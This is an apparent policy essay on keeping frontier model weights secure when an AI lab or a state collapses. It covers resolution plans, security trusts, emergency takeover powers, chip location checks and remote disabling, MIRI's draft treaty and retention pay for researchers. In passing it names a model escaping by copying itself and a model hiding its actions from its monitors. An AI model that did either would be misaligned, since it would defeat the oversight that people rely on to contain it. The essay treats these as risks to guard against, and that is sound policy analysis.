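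The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that Anthropic should not have promised to preserve its models' weights, though he accepts in *On model weight preservation* (2025) that the company has a considerable case for doing so. He gives the example of a model that turns out, after it is already on sale, to be extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping its weights might be unacceptably reckless, because someone could steal them or the model could escape by copying itself. If this is plausible, he argues, nobody should promise to keep the weights. He also rejects preserving models to make them behave better, because he thinks a company should never build a model it has to placate.

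*Model weight preservation* finds the danger fairly compelling and argues that a promise with safety exceptions is more credible than an absolute one. It also questions the welfare argument, because keeping one copy of the weights may do no more for a model's survival than storing a dead person's DNA does for that person's. The essay acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, since weights encode a model's psychology while DNA does not encode a person's.

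When a lab fails, the conflict between preserving its models and deleting them is probably smaller than it looks. Most of the models that Anthropic has promised to keep are old, and anyone can download a better one free. A university or library could store those. The newest and unreleased models are harder cases, but for many of them sealing is a reasonable substitute for deletion. A reader of Häggström's post suggested keeping a dangerous model offline in a maximum-security facility, where researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date. A custodian could also review that date as public models caught up. Waiting would not help if a model's skill at making weapons stayed dangerous however many other models had it, so such a model should be deleted.

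### A living will for a lab

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress made the largest banks write resolution plans, often called living wills. A bank has to identify the services the economy can't do without, such as payments, and explain how they would continue. It also works out how much cash each subsidiary would need during a wind-down, which staff and contracts keep the shared computer systems running, and which businesses it could sell.

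The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans. If both find that a plan is not credible, the bank must correct it. If it doesn't, they can make it hold more capital, limit its growth and eventually order it to sell businesses. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest American banks. That December they decided that Wells Fargo had still not fixed its plan, and they barred it from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank companies until it did.

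Plans for winding down failing banks have a mixed record in real failures. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first in December 2022 and failed the following March, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. When Credit Suisse was failing that month, the Swiss government arranged a sale to UBS over a weekend instead of using the plan regulators had prepared. Nobody has yet wound down a giant bank according to its living will. Much of the benefit may come earlier, when a bank has to learn how it works in order to write the plan.

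No American law requires AI labs to write a resolution plan, and no lab is known to have published one. A useful plan would list all the lab's models, including unreleased ones that a bankruptcy trustee might not know about, and say where the copies are and who has the keys. It would name the employees needed to keep the weights secure and explain how to pay them. It would include the cloud provider's written agreement to keep guarding the machines for some weeks without payment. It would also say which models the estate may sell and which it must seal, so that a judge would not have to work this out under pressure from creditors.

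Regulators could test a plan for securing model weights with a drill. They might arrive at a lab on a Friday, send the most senior people home, and ask the deputies to find and seal every copy of one model within a day. Regulators would learn more from the result than from a long document. The plan would need good protection, because a thief could use it to find the weights.

West Hawaii Today's *We may face another ‘too big to fail’ scenario* (2024) compared AI labs to banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank's failure spreads through debts it can't pay, whereas the danger from a lab lies in what it owns. Bank regulators can also take over a bank before it runs out of money, and the FDIC has its own fund to pay for the takeover. These advantages would be hard to reproduce for labs.

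### Money for the guards

The owners of American nuclear power stations must set money aside for dismantling them, usually in a trust that the company doesn't control. A lab could set money aside for security in the same way. For Halden, an invented lab, a full year of its security team would cost $48 million, about what it spends on renting chips in a day and a half.

For a sum this small, how the money is legally held matters more than the amount. If the lab keeps it in its own bank account, it becomes part of the bankruptcy estate and creditors will claim it. An independent trustee who could spend it only on guarding and sealing the weights would have a much better chance of protecting it from creditors. The trustee could also withhold part of each person's pay until they had handed over their keys and the register of copies.

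### Power to take over

The FDIC can close a bank on a Friday evening, take charge of everything in it and reopen it under new management on Monday, but no agency can do this to an AI lab. A president who tried it without authority from Congress might lose in court, as Harry Truman did in 1952 when the Supreme Court ruled against his seizure of the country's steel mills.

The nearest thing to such a law is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do so. The company would then have to preserve the weights and operating records, and an inspector could check on site that it had obeyed. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48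 hours, but it would have to comply in the meantime.

The bill is poorly suited to a failing lab. An order requires an incident, such as a model hiding its actions from its monitors or causing at least ten deaths, and insolvency and mass resignation do not count. The bill also covers only companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A lab that had closed its service to save money might fall outside the law just as its weights became easiest to steal, and a research lab that had never sold anything would not be covered. Fines of up to $20 million a day would do little to deter a company that had run out of money.

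Congress could fix this by adding a few triggers. The duty to preserve weights would be harder to adapt. It makes sense in an investigation, because the weights are evidence, but after a collapse it would prevent a custodian from deleting a model that nobody could afford to protect.

### Finding the chips and switching them off

The most detailed proposals for controlling chips come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California whose leaders expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt the most advanced AI development. Scher and colleagues regard it as politically out of reach for now. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft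 of a Treaty, with Annotations*, warns that it is meant as an illustration and was not written by policymakers.

The companion text would give every country 120 days to find and list all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, and would require countries to move these clusters to sites that inspectors can visit. Running a model with 2 trillion parameters takes at least 25 H100s, so the register should include any cluster that could run a stolen model of that size. Smaller groups of chips may stay where they are, however, and a thief could still quietly combine two or three of them to run such a model.

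A register soon goes out of date unless someone can check it. In 2025 the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, called for exported AI chips to be able to confirm their location. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has come from at most

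200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

A smuggler can make the chip look farther from the server by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer. The signature is the weak point, because someone who extracts the chip's secret key can put it in another machine near the server, which will answer while the chip is somewhere else. A chip without a network connection doesn't answer at all, so the inspector learns only that something may be wrong.

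Location checks on chips are meant to detect smuggling, and they help much less in a collapse. If a militia takes over a data centre, every chip is still at its registered address, so the checks would not reveal the takeover.

Remote disabling would be more useful during a collapse. A chip could be built to stop working unless it receives a new digital permit every few weeks. Scher and colleagues include remote deactivation among the methods in their treaty, but they think current technology probably has flaws that would let owners get around it. Until it improves, they would rely on inspectors in the building or keep the chips switched off, but inspectors are among the first people to leave a collapsing country.

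A cheaper measure in the same draft is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training needed far more communication between chips than running a model did, so slow cables would keep whoever seized a data centre from training a successor there, but not from running a stolen model.

Chip makers object to such switches. Nvidia wrote in 2025 that its chips had no kill switch and should not have one, because hackers and hostile states could use it too. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest, but the objection is sound. A fault in the permit system could shut down computers in hospitals and banks as well as the militia's. Chips already in data centres would also need retrofitting, so a mechanism designed now would take several years of replacement to cover most of the world's compute.

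### What the draft treaty asks of researchers

MIRI's proposed treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, deliberately putting many AI researchers out of work. They would still know how to do that research, so the treaty has to address nearly the same problem as the science centres in Moscow and Kyiv did.

Article IX would have each country set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and to punish anyone who broke the ban. The United States and China would interview people who had worked on banned topics, and officials from the researcher's own country might sit in. They would also monitor where these people worked and place auditors in organisations such as former AI labs. The version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also includes monitoring the researchers' "whereabouts".

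Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment and for using incentives alongside penalties. It is a better precedent for incentives than for monitoring, because the centre monitored only the projects it funded and all the scientists had applied voluntarily. Article IX includes penalties and surveillance but no salaries. The drafters' commentary does mention Project Overcast, the secret US programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as evidence that a state can control experts by paying them well.

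The drafters say the penalties might need to be severe. Another article would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and the commentary adds payment. These measures could work quite well if most researchers accepted the halt as lawful. But in a collapse, people who expected interviews and surveillance would have a reason to leave before the agency found them, much as Chinese founders may have learned from the Manus case not to accept invitations to Beijing.

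An agency that wanted to track the researchers at the top AI companies would have to follow roughly 5,000 people, according to an estimate by Scher and colleagues. They added up the contributors named in the publications of six leading developers, from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and raised the total of 2,708 to allow for companies that don't name their staff. They think that only some hundreds of these researchers are critical. David Luan, who led an Amazon AI lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. An agency can keep track of 5,000 people, but tracking all of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would be harder.

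### Four billion dollars

Suppose a government decided to pay people instead. If it offered 1,000 researchers $2 million a year each for two years, the bill would be

1,000 × $2 million × 2 = $4 billion.

The ISTC spent a little over $860 million on projects between 1994 and 2012. The AI fund would cost more than four and a half times as much in just two years, or perhaps two and a half to three times as much after inflation. It would reach 1,000 people at $4 million each, compared with about 74,000 people at roughly $11,600 each for the ISTC.

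The total depends heavily on who is on the list and for how long.

| Researchers | Period | Pay per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6 months | $2 million | $150 million |
| 1,000 | 6 months | $2 million | $1 billion |
| 1,000 | 2 years | $2 million | $4 billion |
| 150 | 2 years | $20 million | $6 billion |
| 5,000 | 2 years | $2 million | $20 billion |

A rich country could afford four billion dollars, which is a little over three months of the rent that Anthropic pays for one data centre. But it would not buy much loyalty in a normal market. Satya Nadella thought that hiring OpenAI's staff in 2023 could have cost Microsoft about $32 million per person. Andrew Tulloch's reported package at Meta works out at $250 million a year, so two years of his pay would use up an eighth of the fund.

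The fund would be most useful if several labs failed at once, because $2 million a year might then be the best offer. A government could write the rules and the list now and leave the money unspent until then, whereas the ISTC's founders did this work after the crisis had begun.

Security engineers and key holders should probably come before the most famous people on the list. They cost much less, and whether the weights get out depends on a few weeks of their work.

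### Four months' lead

These safeguards may not be worth the trouble, because a model as good as the stolen one will soon be free to download. Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026, according to the latest measurement, by Epoch AI. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that after a pause by the United States alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That estimate compares countries rather than open and closed models, but the gap is of similar size.

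The objection is a good argument against elaborate protection for models that a lab already sells. A safeguard that takes a year to set up after the collapse would protect nothing of value. But Epoch's figure is based on models that the public can use. If a lab keeps a model in-house for six months before selling it, a thief who takes it on the first day has a model about ten months ahead of any that the public can download. The gap could also widen, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and officials in Beijing have discussed keeping the most capable future ones in China.

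If a model can find flaws in widely used software, containing its weights for ten months may give the software's makers enough time to fix them before everyone has a model that can do the same. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that nobody can withdraw weights once they are public, so containment can only provide a delay of this kind. If ten months is enough, there is less reason to pay people for two years to protect a set of weights. Paying for longer makes sense only for a team that could build the next model.

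### Paying for other people's risks

A lab that expects a rescue has less reason to avoid needing one. Companies that could not pay for the damage they might cause already have too little reason to take care, and competition makes this worse. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) and Lawfare, which present the same proposal for making rival labs share liability, point out that a company diverting computing power to safety may fall behind those that don't.

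The fund should pay to protect the weights without bailing out the company. It would cover guards' wages and a custodian's fee, while shareholders would lose everything, as in any other bankruptcy. Labs could also pay into the fund beforehand, as banks do for deposit insurance, with higher premiums for those that failed their drills. If five leading developers split a $4 billion fund equally, each would owe $800 million.

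Retention pay is harder to defend, because some of it would go to the people who took the risks. A founder who bet the company on one enormous training run might get $2 million a year after the bet failed. A fund could exclude directors and executives, but some of them know more than anyone else about how to build the next model. Western governments faced the same choice in the 1990s, and they paid people who had built illegal biological weapons because not paying them seemed worse.

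### One holder for everything

Custody may put a company's strongest models in the hands of a government with its own plans for them. Americans had reason to worry about this in 2026. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal safety standards for AI, the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called this a de facto licensing system and warned against giving any president sole control over such an important industry. An emergency power to seize failing labs would increase the government's control, and an official could be tempted to declare a healthy lab failing.

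Splitting a model's decryption key among several holders would partly protect against government misuse. A government holding one of five shares could help seal the model but could not open it alone. A law could also forbid the custodian to run the model, require a judge's approval within days and set a date on which custody ends. But a government that controls the courts and the police can also put pressure on the other key holders, so these safeguards would restrain an ordinary administration much better than one that was already ignoring the law.

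Rival countries may also misread an effort to secure a lab's weights. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the more dangerous Americans say their models are, the more reason China has to treat American labs as part of a national-security project. If American officials took custody of a lab's weights, Beijing might reasonably suspect that they planned to use the models.

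### When the failing state has nuclear weapons

Most of these safeguards assume a working court or government. If a nuclear-armed state collapsed with a frontier lab on its territory, other countries could hardly send in a team to seize the servers. The Americans who secured Soviet uranium and warheads were invited by host governments that were poor but functioning.

MIRI's treaty would not solve this either. Inspectors must be given access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but they rely on the country's own government to let them in. The inspection also needs the consent of every member of the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. If either of them were the collapsing country, its representative could veto the inspection, or it might have no representative whom the others recognised. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still describes the draft as an agreement between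 those two countries.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team responds to a related objection, that some countries would never join. It argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter development elsewhere. This is plausible for new training runs, which need a steady supply of chips. The argument is much weaker for a collapse, because the chips and weights are already on site and someone can use them immediately.

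Outsiders would have more influence over anything outside the building. They could freeze copies stored with foreign cloud companies, stop delivering spare parts, and offer visas and jobs to engineers who got out. They might also get help from people inside, if they knew whom to call. The security teams of American and Chinese AI labs could get to know each other at little cost, as American and Russian weapons scientists did in 1992. They would have to start while both governments were stable enough to allow it.
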